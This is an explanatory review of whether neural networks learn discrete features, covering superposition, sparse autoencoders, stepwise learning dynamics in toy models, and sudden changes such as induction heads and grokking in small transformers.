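# Do neural networks learn discrete features? When feature-like units appear in training, and how separate they are

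## What a feature is, and three ways it could be discrete

A neural network turns an input into an output through a series of layers. Between layers, the input is represented only by a list of numbers called an activation. A language model, which predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a text, computes an activation at every layer for every token it reads. Within a given model, these lists all have the same length, 512 numbers in the small open model Pythia-70M and 1,024 in the larger Pythia-410M, and each can be pictured as an arrow in a space with that many dimensions. How each layer computes its activation depends on the network's weights, which training adjusts in many small steps. Some developers publish copies of the weights saved during training, called checkpoints. The Pythia models come with 154 checkpoints each, which is one reason researchers often use them to study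 how networks develop.

A network's weights and activations vary continuously, apart from the rounding of computer arithmetic. Yet researchers commonly describe what they find inside a network as a list of separate features, such as one for apostrophes, one for words beginning with "w", and one for the Golden Gate Bridge. These divisions may exist in the network, or the method used to find them may cut something continuous into pieces. If the features are real, they may appear at identifiable moments in training or form slowly throughout it.

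A neuron, a single entry in the list of numbers, is a poor candidate for a unit because it can respond to several unrelated things. *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023) describes a neuron in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, web requests and Korean text. Researchers call such neurons polysemantic and have mostly turned to features instead, which are properties of the input that a network represents and that need not correspond to any single neuron. The term "feature" has no settled definition. *Toy Models of Superposition* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) considers three definitions and leans towards one, roughly a property to which a large enough network would devote a neuron, without committing to it. *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (Lee, Canby and colleagues, 2026) uses the word for any concept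 or relation in the input that researchers try to measure in activations or to change by editing them.

### Features as directions

Most work in the area starts from the linear representation hypothesis. In the form that Elhage and colleagues made popular, each feature has its own direction in activation space, and an activation is the sum of the directions of the features present, each multiplied by its strength:

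x ≈ f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + f₃d₃ + …

Here x is the activation, d₁ is the direction of the first feature, and f₁ is its strength on this input. In the best-known illustration, subtracting the word vector for "man" from the one for "king" and adding the one for "woman" gives a vector near the one for "queen". Interventions give more direct support. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic found a direction for the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet, and when they increased its strength, the model wrote more about the bridge.

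Lee and colleagues separate a strong version of the hypothesis, on which all features are directions, from a weak one, on which some are. Counterexamples have refuted the strong version. A type of recurrent network stores token position in concentric shells, and Engels, Michaud and colleagues, in *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, found weekdays and months arranged in circles. The weak version is nearly impossible to refute, since one good example makes it true. Whether a network looks linear also depends on which features researchers test for. In 2023 Nanda and colleagues examined a network trained on records of the board game Othello, using linear probes, which are simple classifiers that read a property off the activations. Probes for black and white discs reached only 62 to 75 per cent accuracy, while probes for "my disc" and "your disc" reached 99 per cent.

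Chris Olah conceded in Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2024) that the 2022 definition had merged two ideas. The first is that a feature is one-dimensional, a single direction. The second is that features are linear in the mathematical sense, so two features together produce the sum of their vectors, and a more intense feature produces a longer vector in the same direction. Days of the week arranged in a circle violate the first idea but can satisfy the second, which Olah thought was the deeper property. *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (2026) acknowledges that the linear representation hypothesis still has no agreed formulation, and *The Linear Representation Hypothesis Needs a Group Action* (2026) treats it as several claims.

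Under this hypothesis, one-dimensional features would be discrete in the sense that one could in principle list and count them. But their strengths, f₁, f₂ and so on, are continuous, and nothing in the formula makes a feature either present or absent.

### Superposition

A space of 512 dimensions has at most 512 directions that are all at right angles to one another. If a network represents more than 512 features in that space, some of their directions must overlap. This is called superposition.

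Suppose the three directions A, B and C each have length one and point to the corners of an equilateral triangle, 120 degrees apart. The dot product, which measures how far two directions agree, is then −½ for any two of them. A later layer can estimate each feature's strength by taking the dot product of the activation with that feature's direction. If only A is present, at strength 1, the estimates are 1 for A and −½ for B and C. A ReLU, the common operation that replaces negative numbers with zero, removes the two errors and gives the correct strengths of 1, 0 and 0. If A and B are both present at strength 1, the estimates are ½, ½ and −1, so after the ReLU the network has the correct two features at half their strength. If all three are present at strength 1, the directions cancel, so the activation and all three estimates are zero.

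The scheme therefore helps only when features are sparse, meaning that few are present at a time. Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on synthetic data and obtained this triangle along with other regular shapes. As they smoothly varied the sparsity of the data, the best arrangement jumped from one shape to another, which they called a phase change. The jump occurs between networks trained on different data, not during the training of one network. They warned that it was very unclear how much of this carries over to real networks.

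Real activations have hundreds or thousands of dimensions, and such spaces hold far more almost-perpendicular directions than perpendicular ones, so the interference between any two features can be much smaller than in the triangle. Under superposition, researchers can't tell how many features a layer holds from its width or identify the features from single neurons, so they have to search for the directions. Even when a layer holds a feature, the next layer may not be able to recover it with a linear operation. *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* (2026) makes this distinction precise.

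### How a sparse autoencoder works

The standard tool for finding features is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that learns to rebuild another network's activations by combining a few vectors at a time from a large set called the dictionary. Each of the SAE's internal units, or latents, sets how much one of these vectors contributes. Bricken and colleagues trained SAEs on 8 billion activations from a layer of 512 neurons, with dictionaries ranging from 512 to 131,072 vectors.

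An activation x passes through an SAE in this order.

1. The encoder computes one number per latent, a weighted sum of the entries of x plus a constant. This number is a first estimate of how strongly the latent's pattern is present.
2. A threshold turns most of these numbers into zeros. In the original design a ReLU does this, so that fᵢ = max(0, zᵢ), where zᵢ is the encoder's number for latent i and fᵢ the strength that survives.
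3. The decoder multiplies each latent's dictionary vector dᵢ by its strength and adds the results to a constant vector b. The sum, x̂ = b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …, is the reconstruction.

Training adjusts the encoder and the decoder to reduce a loss with two parts:

loss = ‖x − x̂‖² + α(|f₁| + |f₂| + …)

The left-hand term is the squared reconstruction error. The other is the sparsity penalty, here the sum of the strengths (an L1 penalty), weighted by the constant α. Without a penalty of this kind, the problem would have no definite answer, because when there are more dictionary vectors than dimensions, many combinations rebuild the same activation equally well. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) also holds every dictionary vector at a fixed length. Otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty just by halving its strengths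 and doubling the lengths of its vectors.

An L1 penalty makes the SAE underestimate how strongly features are present. Suppose an activation consists of one dictionary vector of length one at true strength s. The SAE chooses the latent's value f to minimise (s − f)² + αf, which gives f = s − α/2. Every strength therefore comes out too small by α/2, and any signal weaker than α/2 is set to zero. Later methods keep the latents sparse in other ways. A TopK SAE drops the penalty, keeps the k largest latents for each activation and sets the rest to zero. JumpReLU gives each latent a learned threshold, leaving values above it unchanged and setting values below it to zero. He, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Read Out*, combine such a gate with a penalty that levels off for large contributions, so it does not keep pushing active latents towards zero as L1 does.

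All of these designs impose some discreteness. With a JumpReLU threshold of 0.5, an encoder value of 0.49 becomes 0 while 0.51 remains 0.51, so a quantity that rises smoothly in the network jumps from 0 to about 0.5 in the SAE. TopK fixes the number of active latents in advance, whatever the data. And an SAE has 4,096 countable units because somebody chose that size. Bricken and colleagues took no position on whether models are in some fundamental sense composed of features or whether features are a convenient description after the fact, though they thought the similarity of features across different models pointed to something real.

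Following features through training requires matching them between checkpoints, but SAEs trained separately on each checkpoint number their latents differently. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024) introduced the crosscoder in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing* to compare layers and models. It avoids the matching by training one SAE on all of them together. Ge, Shu and colleagues (2025) adapted it to checkpoints in *Evolution of Concepts in Language Model Pre-Training*. The encoder adds up evidence from every checkpoint and produces a single strength per latent for each token. A separate decoder for each checkpoint then rebuilds that checkpoint's activation. A latent keeps its identity as long as it responds to the same inputs, even if its direction changes. At checkpoints where the feature does not yet exist, the sparsity penalty drives the latent's decoder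 vector towards zero length, so a plot of that length over training serves as the feature's growth curve. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, found that when a crosscoder compares two models, the latents exclusive to one of them tend to respond to more inputs and to more unrelated things, which makes them hard to interpret. Latents that exist at only some checkpoints may deserve similar caution.

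### Sudden onset, separateness and all-or-nothing use

A network's features can be called discrete in three senses. Sudden onset means that a unit forms within a short stretch of training. Separateness means that the units are countable and do not blend into one another. All-or-nothing use means that later layers respond to whether a unit is present and hardly at all to how strong it is. None of these properties implies another.

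Sudden onset and separateness are independent, as two invented examples show. Suppose a network's activations hold no information about weekdays at step 10,000 of training, but by step 10,500 the seven days lie evenly around a circle, with phrases such as "late on Tuesday night" falling between Tuesday and Wednesday. The onset was sudden, but the days are not separate units, because points all the way round the circle are meaningful and nothing about the circle singles out seven of them. Now suppose a network has one direction for Korean text, with nothing similar near it, which strengthens a little at every step from the start of training to the end. That unit is separate, but its onset is gradual. Only an experiment on later layers could show whether they respond to it as simply on or off, or by degree.

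A growth curve would be evidence of sudden onset if it stayed near zero, rose to near its final height within a small fraction of training, and then leveled off. Checkpoints would need to be close enough together to show the rise. The curve should also keep its shape under different measures, especially when a graded score replaces a pass-or-fail one. A steady rise would count against sudden onset, as would a jump that turns out to be gradual under finer measurement.

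Separateness is harder to test, because an SAE returns separate units by construction. The claim that features are separate gains support if SAEs with different random starting points, sizes and designs find the same units, and if networks with random weights do not yield equally tidy ones. It loses support if the units keep splitting as the dictionary grows, or if the space between them has meaning. Olah proposed a way to test whether that space has meaning. If a network represents "midnight on Tuesday" between Tuesday and Wednesday, that is some evidence for one continuous feature instead of seven that tend to occur together. A circle alone is not enough evidence, because *From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* shows that ordered circles of months can also arise when a network compresses one-dimensional features whose occurrences are correlated. Engels and colleagues had already gone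 beyond geometry. They moved activations along the circle and found that the model's output changed predictably.

A natural way to test whether later layers use a feature in an all-or-nothing way is to raise its strength gradually and record how they respond. The claim would be supported if the response stayed flat, changed sharply at some strength and then stayed flat again, whereas a response proportional to the strength would count against it. Olah's account of linearity, in which a longer vector means a more intense version of the same feature, fits a proportional response better. The result can also depend on which output is measured. A language model converts its raw scores for each token into probabilities through an S-shaped function, so a score that rises evenly can look like a switch when plotted as a probability.

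### Why small steps do not settle the matter

Training changes weights by small amounts, but a unit inside a network can still appear suddenly, because its strength can grow quickly without jumping. For example, a unit's strength s, on a scale from 0 to 1, might grow at the rate r·s·(1 − s), which is slow when s is small, faster as s builds on itself, and slow again near 1. If s starts at one in a million, it takes about 11.6/r units of time to reach 0.1 and only 4.4/r more to reach 0.9. If it starts at one in a trillion, it takes 25.4/r to reach 0.1, but still only 4.4/r more to reach 0.9. On a plot of the whole run, this continuous growth looks like a step, and the step looks sharper when s starts smaller.

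It is just as easy to make the opposite error and mistake a smooth internal change for an abrupt one. In *Geometrically Disentangling Concept Learning from the Language Modeling Loss*, Wang, Mallinar and colleagues (2026) point to several controlled experiments in which test scores jumped after a long internal build-up that the scores did not reflect. An especially clear example of a misleading date comes from He and colleagues, who took the activation that Pythia-1B computes at step 1,000 for the prompt "The keys to the cabinet" and decoded it with two versions of the model's readout, the final set of weights that converts activations into scores for words. Given the same activation, the readout from step 1,000 wrongly favours "is", while the readout from the end of training favours "are". Using the model's answers to date when it learned this agreement would therefore partly measure when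 the readout changed.

Whether a feature appears suddenly also depends on how training time is measured and how far apart the checkpoints are. Wang and colleagues look for the steepest rise against the logarithm of the training step, so the interval from step 1,000 to 2,000 counts as much as the interval from 50,000 to 100,000, which contains fifty times as many steps. Ge and colleagues use 20 checkpoints before step 10,000, but towards the end of training their checkpoints are roughly 14,000 steps apart. In that late period, a feature that forms in ten steps can produce the same curve as one that takes ten thousand.

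## Stepwise learning in toy models and in theory

### The S-curve of a linear network

In one of the simplest networks with a hidden layer, gradient descent, the standard training method, produces exactly the self-reinforcing growth from the last section's example. Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli (2013), in *Exact solutions to the nonlinear dynamics of learning*, studied deep linear networks, which multiply the input by one matrix of weights after another, with no ReLU or other nonlinear operation in between. Such a network can learn only a table of correlations between inputs and outputs. Any such table can be broken down into patterns, each of which pairs one direction in the input with one direction in the output and has a strength s that measures how strongly the two go together in the data. The directions are called the table's singular vectors, and the strengths are called its singular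 values.

Take a single pattern in a network with two layers of weights. Let a be the weight that carries the pattern into the hidden layer and b the weight that carries it out. The network has then learned the pattern to the strength u = ab, and its squared error is smallest when u = s. With a suitable unit of time, gradient descent gives

da/dt = b(s − ab) and db/dt = a(s − ab).

Each weight's rate of change contains the other weight as a factor. While both are tiny, both barely move, however large the remaining error is. If they start equal they stay equal, and their product obeys

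du/dt = 2u(s − u).

The solution is a smooth S-curve. The time it takes to get from a starting strength u₀ to a strength u is

t = (1/2s) · ln[u(s − u₀) / u₀(s − u)].

The following times come from this formula, for a strong pattern and a weak one and for two starting strengths.

| Starting strength | Pattern strength | Time to 10% | Time to 50% | Time to 90% | Length of rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
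| 0.001 | 3 | 0.97 | 1.33 | 1.70 | 0.73 |
| 0.001 | 1 | 2.35 | 3.45 | 4.55 | 2.20 |
| 0.000001 | 3 | 2.12 | 2.49 | 2.85 | 0.73 |
| 0.000001 | 1 | 5.81 | 6.91 | 8.01 | 2.20 |

The rise from 10 to 90 per cent always takes 2.2/s, so here too a smaller starting value delays the rise without slowing it. If a network trains on both patterns at once with a starting value of 0.001, its squared error begins near 10, falls to about 1 as it learns the strong pattern, stays near 1 for a while, and then falls to zero as it learns the weak one.

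The initial plateau comes from having two layers. A one-layer network with a single weight w would follow dw/dt = s − w, so it would learn fastest at the start.

The derivation assumes that the inputs are uncorrelated and equally variable, that the starting weights keep the patterns from interacting, and that a equals b. To test how much these conditions matter, Saxe and colleagues trained linear networks from small random weights on 32 input patterns. They paired each pattern with 1,000 output properties generated from a branching tree. The formula approximated the measured curves reasonably well. It also came close for a network with a nonlinear hidden layer on the same task, though they expected this agreement to depend on the problem.

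A pattern may not be a separate unit, even if it forms suddenly. The patterns are directions determined by the data, and they need not line up with individual hidden neurons. If two patterns have exactly the same strength, any rotated pair of directions in the plane they span describes the data equally well, so the data determine the plane but not a unique pair of patterns within it.

### From one partial solution to the next

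When u is exactly zero, du/dt is also zero, so a network with all its weights at zero would never learn. But even a tiny push away from zero starts the growth. Such a point, where the gradient vanishes but the error still falls in some directions, is called a saddle point. A linear network has further saddle points wherever it has fully learned some patterns and the rest are still at zero. Saxe and colleagues point out that the only stable point is the one where the network has learned the strongest patterns, as many as the hidden layer can represent. Training that starts from small weights passes close to one saddle after another and slows down near each. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle learning.

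Martin, Bach and Biroli (2026), in *Silent Alignment in Two-Layer Linear Networks*, give a precise version. Let ρ be the squared scale of the starting weights. In the limit where ρ shrinks to zero, the network at time t has learned every pattern stronger than

log(1/ρ) / 2t

and none of the weaker ones, as long as its hidden layer has room. The threshold falls as training goes on, so the patterns enter in order of strength. Near each saddle the network waits for a time proportional to log(1/ρ). The move to the next saddle takes a time that does not grow as ρ shrinks. That is the S-curve's behaviour again, now for many patterns at once and from a partly random start.

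Martin and colleagues also find that a pattern's direction and strength develop at different times. Early in training, while the network's output is still close to zero and the loss has not moved, its internal directions already turn towards those of the data. Their strengths grow only later. Earlier work had named this silent alignment, and Martin and colleagues conclude that the loss alone is a poor guide to when features are learned. Some measures of individual features have the same problem. Comparing directions between checkpoints would date a feature to the silent phase, whereas tracking the length of a vector, as in the growth curves from crosscoders, would date it to the later rise.

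Whether the steps stay distinct depends on how far apart the strengths are. In the S-curve model with a starting strength of 0.001, patterns of strength 1.1 and 1 reach half strength only 0.27 time units apart, while each rise takes 2 units or more, so the two steps merge into one slope. For the weaker pattern to lag by the full length of its rise, the starting strength would have to be around 10⁻²¹. The directions also take longer to separate when the strengths are similar. According to Martin and colleagues, the stronger of two neighbouring patterns outgrows the weaker by a factor of e^(2 × difference in strength × t), where t is time, so patterns of strength 1.1 and 1 need twenty times as long to separate as patterns of strength 3 and 1.

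Large networks learn many patterns, whose strengths can be close enough to form a continuum. Martin and colleagues show that in this case the staircase becomes a continuous front that moves from strong patterns to weak ones. The loss falls smoothly, but each direction still goes from unlearned to fully learned at the front. So a smooth loss curve is not evidence that the individual units grew slowly. To make the front visible in simulation, the researchers used networks with 500 input dimensions and set ρ to 10⁻⁴⁰, far below the scales engineers use to train working models.

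All of the theory assumes small starting weights. *Alternating Gradient Flows* (2025) predicts the order, timing and size of the drops in loss for two-layer networks, and proves that the prediction matches gradient descent for one type, diagonal linear networks, as the starting weights go to zero. *Deep Learning as Neural Low-Degree Filtering* (2026) estimates that a two-layer nonlinear network with d inputs spends about log(d)/λ of training time near each saddle, where λ is the strength of the corresponding direction. This estimate assumes that the starting weights are of size d^(−1/2) and that the directions differ clearly in strength.

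Much less is settled for deeper networks. *Towards Understanding Gradient Flow Dynamics of Homogeneous Neural Networks Beyond the Origin* (2025) lists proofs for diagonal linear networks and for two-layer networks under assumptions about the data, but only a conjecture for wider classes of network. *Learning Neural Networks by Neuron Pursuit* (2025) says that establishing saddle-to-saddle learning over the whole of training remains an open problem, especially in deeper networks. Practical training also takes finite, noisy steps, and *Do Deep Networks Forget Initialization?* (2026) argues that these steps can erase structure inherited from the starting weights that idealised continuous training might preserve. We therefore can't yet determine from the theory whether a language model with ordinary starting weights learns this way.

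Learning features in sequence is not always a sign of saddles, so researchers who observe it still have to work out the cause. *Minor First, Major Last* (2026) examines sharpness-aware minimisation, a training method that favours solutions whose loss stays low when the weights shift slightly. It finds that this method emphasises weaker features early and stronger ones later, across a wide range of starting scales, without the network lingering near saddles. Ordinary gradient descent does not show this effect.

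A weak unit in a network might take hold, strengthen and later settle, roughly as a solid does in a precipitation reaction. Mixing solutions of silver nitrate and sodium chloride produces tiny clusters of solid silver chloride. Clusters that pass a critical size grow quickly, and the solid then slowly rearranges itself. The analogy is limited because a cluster needs a random fluctuation to reach the critical size, whereas u in the S-curve grows without any randomness.

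### Polygons in the toy model of superposition

A linear network can never represent more patterns than its hidden layer has dimensions. To study superposition, Elhage and colleagues in 2022 added a ReLU to a very small network and asked it to squeeze n features into m dimensions, with m smaller than n, and then recover them. Its equation is

y = ReLU(WᵀWx + b).

The input x is a list of n numbers, one per feature. The matrix W turns it into m numbers, and column i of W is the direction the network gives to feature i. The transposed matrix Wᵀ turns the m numbers back into n, and the constants b shift each of these before the ReLU produces the output y. Each feature is absent with a fixed probability and otherwise has a random strength between 0 and 1. Training minimises the squared difference between y and x, weighted by each feature's importance.

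Giving a feature its own direction lowers the error, but overlap between directions raises it. In a linear network, any overlap adds error, and representing more than m features never lowers the error overall. With the ReLU, as in the earlier triangle example, features whose directions are more than 90 degrees apart do not interfere with each other when only one feature is present.

The smallest case, a network with one dimension for two equally important features, shows why the best arrangement can change abruptly. Each feature is present with probability p. The network can use the dimension for one feature and always output the average for the other, which gives an error of p/3 − p²/4. Or it can store both in opposite directions, as +1 and −1, which is called superposition. Recovery is then perfect unless both are present, and the error is p²/3. At p = 0.9 the errors are 0.10 and 0.27,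 so ignoring a feature is better. At p = 0.1 they are 0.031 and 0.003, so superposition is better. Both errors vary smoothly with p, but the better arrangement switches abruptly at p = 4/7, where they are equal.

With more features, the arrangements become regular shapes. Elhage and colleagues trained networks with five features and two dimensions. When the features were dense, the network kept the two most important at right angles and dropped the others. At 80 per cent sparsity it stored four features as two opposite pairs, and at 90 per cent it stored all five as a pentagon. They then varied how often one feature occurred. As that feature became rarer, the pentagon deformed smoothly. When it was about two and a half times rarer than the rest, the best solution switched abruptly to two opposite pairs and left the rare feature out.

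This phase change with sparsity is a change in the best available solution. Training often failed to find that solution because gradient descent has trouble moving from one shape to another, so Elhage and colleagues had to fit each model several times and keep the run with the lowest loss.

For larger networks they defined a feature's dimensionality, the fraction of a dimension that it has to itself:

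Dᵢ = ‖Wᵢ‖² / Σⱼ(Ŵᵢ·Wⱼ)²

Here Ŵᵢ is feature i's direction scaled to length one, and the sum runs over all features, including i. Each feature in an opposite pair gets 1/(1 + 1) = 1/2. In a triangle each gets 1/(1 + ¼ + ¼) = 2/3, and in a pentagon 2/5. Across networks with 400 equally important features and 30 dimensions, the measured values clustered at fractions like these, with few in between. Elhage and colleagues thought parts of this picture seemed too elegant to be true, and suspected that it was partly specific to the toy model.

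Their evidence on training time is more limited. For one network, whose features all ended up in opposite pairs, they plotted each feature's dimensionality over training. Some features jumped from one value to another and swapped places, and the loss dropped suddenly at these jumps, very slightly at the first and more at the second. In another network, with two groups of three correlated features in three dimensions, learning went through distinct stages, each with its own geometric rearrangement and its own stretch of the loss curve. But this was one of several routes training could take. They presented both cases as striking observations for others to investigate.

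These led them to suspect that the smooth loss curves of larger models consist of many small jumps. They pointed to induction heads and grokking, two sudden changes seen in small transformers. The continuous front in linear networks shows that a smooth loss curve can consist of many small jumps, but neither result shows that this happens in a language model.

### Jumps in training and jumps in the posterior

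In *Dynamical versus Bayesian Phase Transitions in a Toy Model of Superposition*, Chen, Lau and colleagues (2023) worked out much of the mathematics behind these jumps for networks with two hidden dimensions. They derived a formula for the loss in the limit of extreme sparsity, where every input contains exactly one feature. They then proved that regular polygons with four to eight corners are critical points, where the gradient is zero. For six features, they listed 18 families of critical points, which differ in the number of corners and in the constants b.

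Three of these show how the network can improve in stages. A pentagon represents five features and ignores the sixth, with a loss of 0.0687. If the network also outputs a constant 1/12 for the missing feature, its average value, the loss falls to 0.0618. A hexagon represents all six features, with a loss of 0.0482.

Chen and colleagues set the stochastic gradient descent (SGD) of ordinary training, which estimates each step from a small batch of examples, beside a different process that also favours different polygons at different times. Bayesian inference starts with a probability distribution over all possible weights and updates it with N examples. The result is the posterior. For large N, the posterior favours the region of weights with the lowest value of

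N·L + λ·log N + constant,

where L is the region's loss and λ, the local learning coefficient, measures its complexity. In the simplest cases λ is half the number of independent directions in which moving the weights changes the loss. A hexagon pins down three numbers that a pentagon leaves free, two in W and one in b, so its λ is 8.5 instead of 7. With few examples the pentagon's lower complexity gives it the advantage. The hexagon's lower loss counts for more with every example, since it enters in proportion to N, while the charge for complexity grows only with log N.

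Their formula predicted a switch from pentagon to hexagon at about 600 examples. When they sampled from the posterior, using ten datasets at each size, the switch came between 600 and 700.

In a separate experiment, Chen and colleagues ran two sets of training runs. In one, they started SGD near a four-cornered solution, with a little noise added, to make transitions easier to see. In the other, they started 400 runs at samples from the posterior for 100 examples. The loss repeatedly plateaued at the values that the theory gives for known critical points, then dropped to the next. Estimated complexity rose as the loss fell. One sequence went from four corners to five, and then to five with the constant guess.

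But the two kinds of transition do not coincide. SGD never made the jump from pentagon to hexagon, the clearest transition in the posterior. Chen and colleagues suggest that this jump may be possible but very unlikely at any given step. A jump in the posterior as N grows depends only on the relative probability of whole regions of weights, whereas training has to pass through the weights between them. Chen and colleagues do conjecture that every jump in training has a corresponding transition in the posterior. Their analysis supported this for all but two of the jumps they observed and was inconclusive for those two.

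The evidence for plateaus is fairly strong, since their heights match losses that Chen and colleagues calculated in advance. However, the runs began from favourable starting points, so they do not show how common such plateaus are from an ordinary random start. The complexity estimates call for more caution, because the estimator returned impossible negative values for some critical points, although it still ranked the solutions correctly. Shirodkar and Narayanan (2026), in *Dead-Direction Signatures*, add that the estimator needs calibration for each task. In their test on small transformers trained on modular addition, it barely distinguished models of different widths, even with nine times the computation.

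### A gradual transition with width

Polygons appear when a network has only a few dimensions or splits a larger space into small independent blocks. Guo, Liu and Gore (2026), in *Emergent Phases of Superposition*, trained the same toy model at a much larger scale, with 10,000 equally important features, about 50 of them active in each input. They varied the width m (the number of hidden dimensions) and counted how many features each trained network represented.

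In narrow networks, only some features were represented by a direction of appreciable length. The share of represented features rose continuously with width until it reached 100 per cent at a critical width, and it stayed there in wider networks. The loss fell slowly with width up to about the same point, then roughly in inverse proportion to width. Physicists call a transition continuous when the quantity that defines it, here the share of represented features, changes without a jump.

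A comparison of costs explains where the transition falls. Write E for the average number of active features and n for the total. Leaving a feature out costs an amount proportional to E/n, whatever the width. Including it exposes its output to interference from the other active features, at a cost that is roughly proportional to E²·log(n/E)/(nm) and so shrinks as the network widens. The two costs are comparable when

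m is of the order of E·log(n/E).

With E = 50 and n = 10,000, this expression equals about 265. Doubling the number of active features to 100 raises it to about 460, so the critical width grows by a factor of about 1.7. The theory gives the critical width only up to a constant factor of order one. The networks were in superposition on both sides of the transition, since they always represented more features than they had dimensions.

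Guo and colleagues trained each network for 30,000 steps and then measured it, so their curve shows a change with width across finished networks, not how any network developed during training. A network just below the critical width could have acquired its features in sudden jumps or by slow growth and still ended with the same share of represented features.

Although the total changed smoothly, individual features were not half represented. Below the critical width, the lengths of the feature vectors fell into two groups, one near zero and one of ordinary size, even though nothing in the data distinguished the features. Widening the network moved features from the near-zero group to the other. The split became less clear when Guo and colleagues made some features more frequent than others, as they would be in natural data. Frequent features were more likely to be represented, and the lengths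 within the represented group varied with frequency, but the two groups remained as long as the frequencies were only moderately unequal.

### Inputs made of separate features

These superposition experiments cannot show that a language model's features are separate, because the experimenters put separate features into the data. Each input is a list with one entry per feature, and the network is trained to return the same list. A network that gives each entry its own direction has recovered a division already in the data. Elhage and colleagues generated synthetic inputs because nobody has a list of the true features in real data.

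Even then, the network does not always keep the features separate. In one of their experiments, six features came in three pairs, and the members of a pair always occurred together, though at unrelated strengths. When the features were rare, the network arranged all six in a hexagon. As they became more frequent, it merged one pair, then two, then all three, and represented only the sum of each merged pair. The number of directions therefore depended on how often the features occurred as well as on how many there were.

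The linear network is less restrictive because its patterns come from the correlations in the data, and it can learn something continuous just as suddenly. Suppose it receives one of the seven weekdays as input and must output that day's similarity to all seven, where similarity depends only on how many days apart two days are. The table of correlations then contains one constant pattern and three pairs of waves, each pair made up of a sine and a cosine of equal strength. The two waves in a pair are learned along the same S-curve if they start at the same strength. Together they span a plane, and for the lowest-frequency pair, the seven days lie evenly around a circle in that plane. Gradient descent can therefore suddenly produce the continuous weekday circle imagined in the last section.

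The design of the task also affects whether later steps treat a feature as all-or-nothing. In the pentagon that Chen and colleagues calculated, each feature vector has length 1.17 and each constant in b is −0.28, so a single feature of strength x produces the output ReLU(1.37x − 0.28). The network ignores the feature below a strength of about 0.2, and above that its output rises linearly with strength. The threshold reduces interference from neighbouring features, and the output is graded above it because the training objective penalises errors in a feature's strength.

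## Sudden changes in small transformers, and the part played by the metric

Nearly all language models are transformers, networks that alternate between two kinds of layer. In an attention layer, several attention heads bring information from earlier tokens to the current one. In a multilayer perceptron (MLP) layer, the network processes each token's activation separately. The belief that transformers acquire units suddenly comes largely from two sets of experiments, one from 2022 on induction heads and one from 2023 on grokking.

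### Induction heads

An induction head helps a model repeat sequences from earlier in the same text. After "The cat sat on the mat. The cat", it raises the score of "sat". Two heads in different layers do this together. The first copies information about the previous token into each token's activation. The second uses that information to find the token that followed the last occurrence of "cat", and raises that token's score. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage and colleagues, 2022) identified such heads by running models on repeated sequences of random tokens, where remembered word pairs don't help.

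"In-context Learning and Induction Heads" followed 34 language models through training and measured how much lower the loss was at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th, which shows how much a model gains from a longer context. Early in training the difference was under 0.15 nats (loss measured with natural logarithms). Between roughly 2.5 and 5 billion tokens of training it rose to about 0.4 nats, and it stayed there for the rest of the run. At 0.4 nats, the model typically gives the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability late in the text as early on. Induction heads formed in the same window, and the loss curve had a visible bump. Models with only one layer, which cannot chain two heads together, showed none of these changes.

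To test whether induction heads caused the improvement, Olsson and colleagues changed the architecture so that a head could match on the previous token by itself. One-layer models then developed the ability, and two-layer models developed it earlier. The researchers also removed heads one at a time, more than 50,000 times. In small models without MLP layers, almost all of the gain from context depended on the induction heads. They did not remove heads from their largest models, which had up to 13 billion parameters (adjustable weights), and called the evidence there correlational.

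The evidence for suddenness is also better in the small models. Each has 200 checkpoints, about one every 50 million tokens, which is enough to trace the shape of a rise. The larger models have 14 or 15, each at twice the step number of the one before. Most of them therefore have checkpoints at about 2.1, 4.3 and 8.6 billion tokens, only one of which falls inside the window. These points could fit either a steady climb or an abrupt jump between 2.1 and 8.6 billion tokens. Each model was also trained only once, and models that shared a dataset read the same text in the same order. Some small models trained on a second dataset showed the same change.

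Induction heads are a less clear-cut kind of unit. Olsson and colleagues scored how well each head found the right earlier token and how well it copied it, and the scores divided the heads less sharply in large models than in small ones. One head in the 13-billion-parameter model, which took part in translating between English, French and German, scored 0.85 for finding the token but only 0.20 for copying it. Whether it counts as an induction head depends on the cutoff. Two years later, in *What needs to go right for an induction head?*, Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) still considered the diversity of these heads and how they form poorly understood.

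A simpler task shows stages like the plateaus in the toy models. In 2024, *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads* examined transformers trained on sequences in which each symbol's probability depends on the previous symbol. The model has to work out the pattern from the sequence itself. The transformers first predicted every symbol with equal probability, then predicted each symbol by how often it had occurred so far. They then moved rapidly to the correct solution, which counts how often each symbol follows another. The study also found evidence that the simpler solution delays the correct one.

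### Grokking, and the build-up before it

Grokking is a delayed jump in test accuracy. A network fits its training examples perfectly while failing on new ones, and gets the new ones right only much later. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) reverse-engineered a one-layer transformer to see what happens between these two stages.

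The network learned addition modulo 113, in which the answer is the remainder after dividing the sum by 113. The researchers trained it on 30 per cent of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers, for 40,000 passes over the data, and tested it on the rest. Training accuracy soon reached 100 per cent, but test accuracy stayed low until around the 10,000th pass and then climbed to nearly 100 per cent. Five runs showed this delay, each with a different random seed, the number that fixes random choices such as the starting weights.

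The finished network adds by rotation, much as one adds hours on a clock face. For a given frequency k, it places the number a at the angle 2πka/113 on a circle. It combines the angles of a and b, and gives each candidate answer c the score

cos(2πk(a + b − c)/113),

which is highest when c is correct. One frequency does not separate the candidates well. At k = 14, an answer that is too large by 8 scores 0.998, against 1 for the correct answer. But at k = 35 the same wrong answer scores −0.99. The network used five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52), and if they count equally, this wrong answer totals 1.4 and the correct one 5. When Nanda and colleagues removed these five frequencies, performance fell to chance. Removing all the others improved it slightly.

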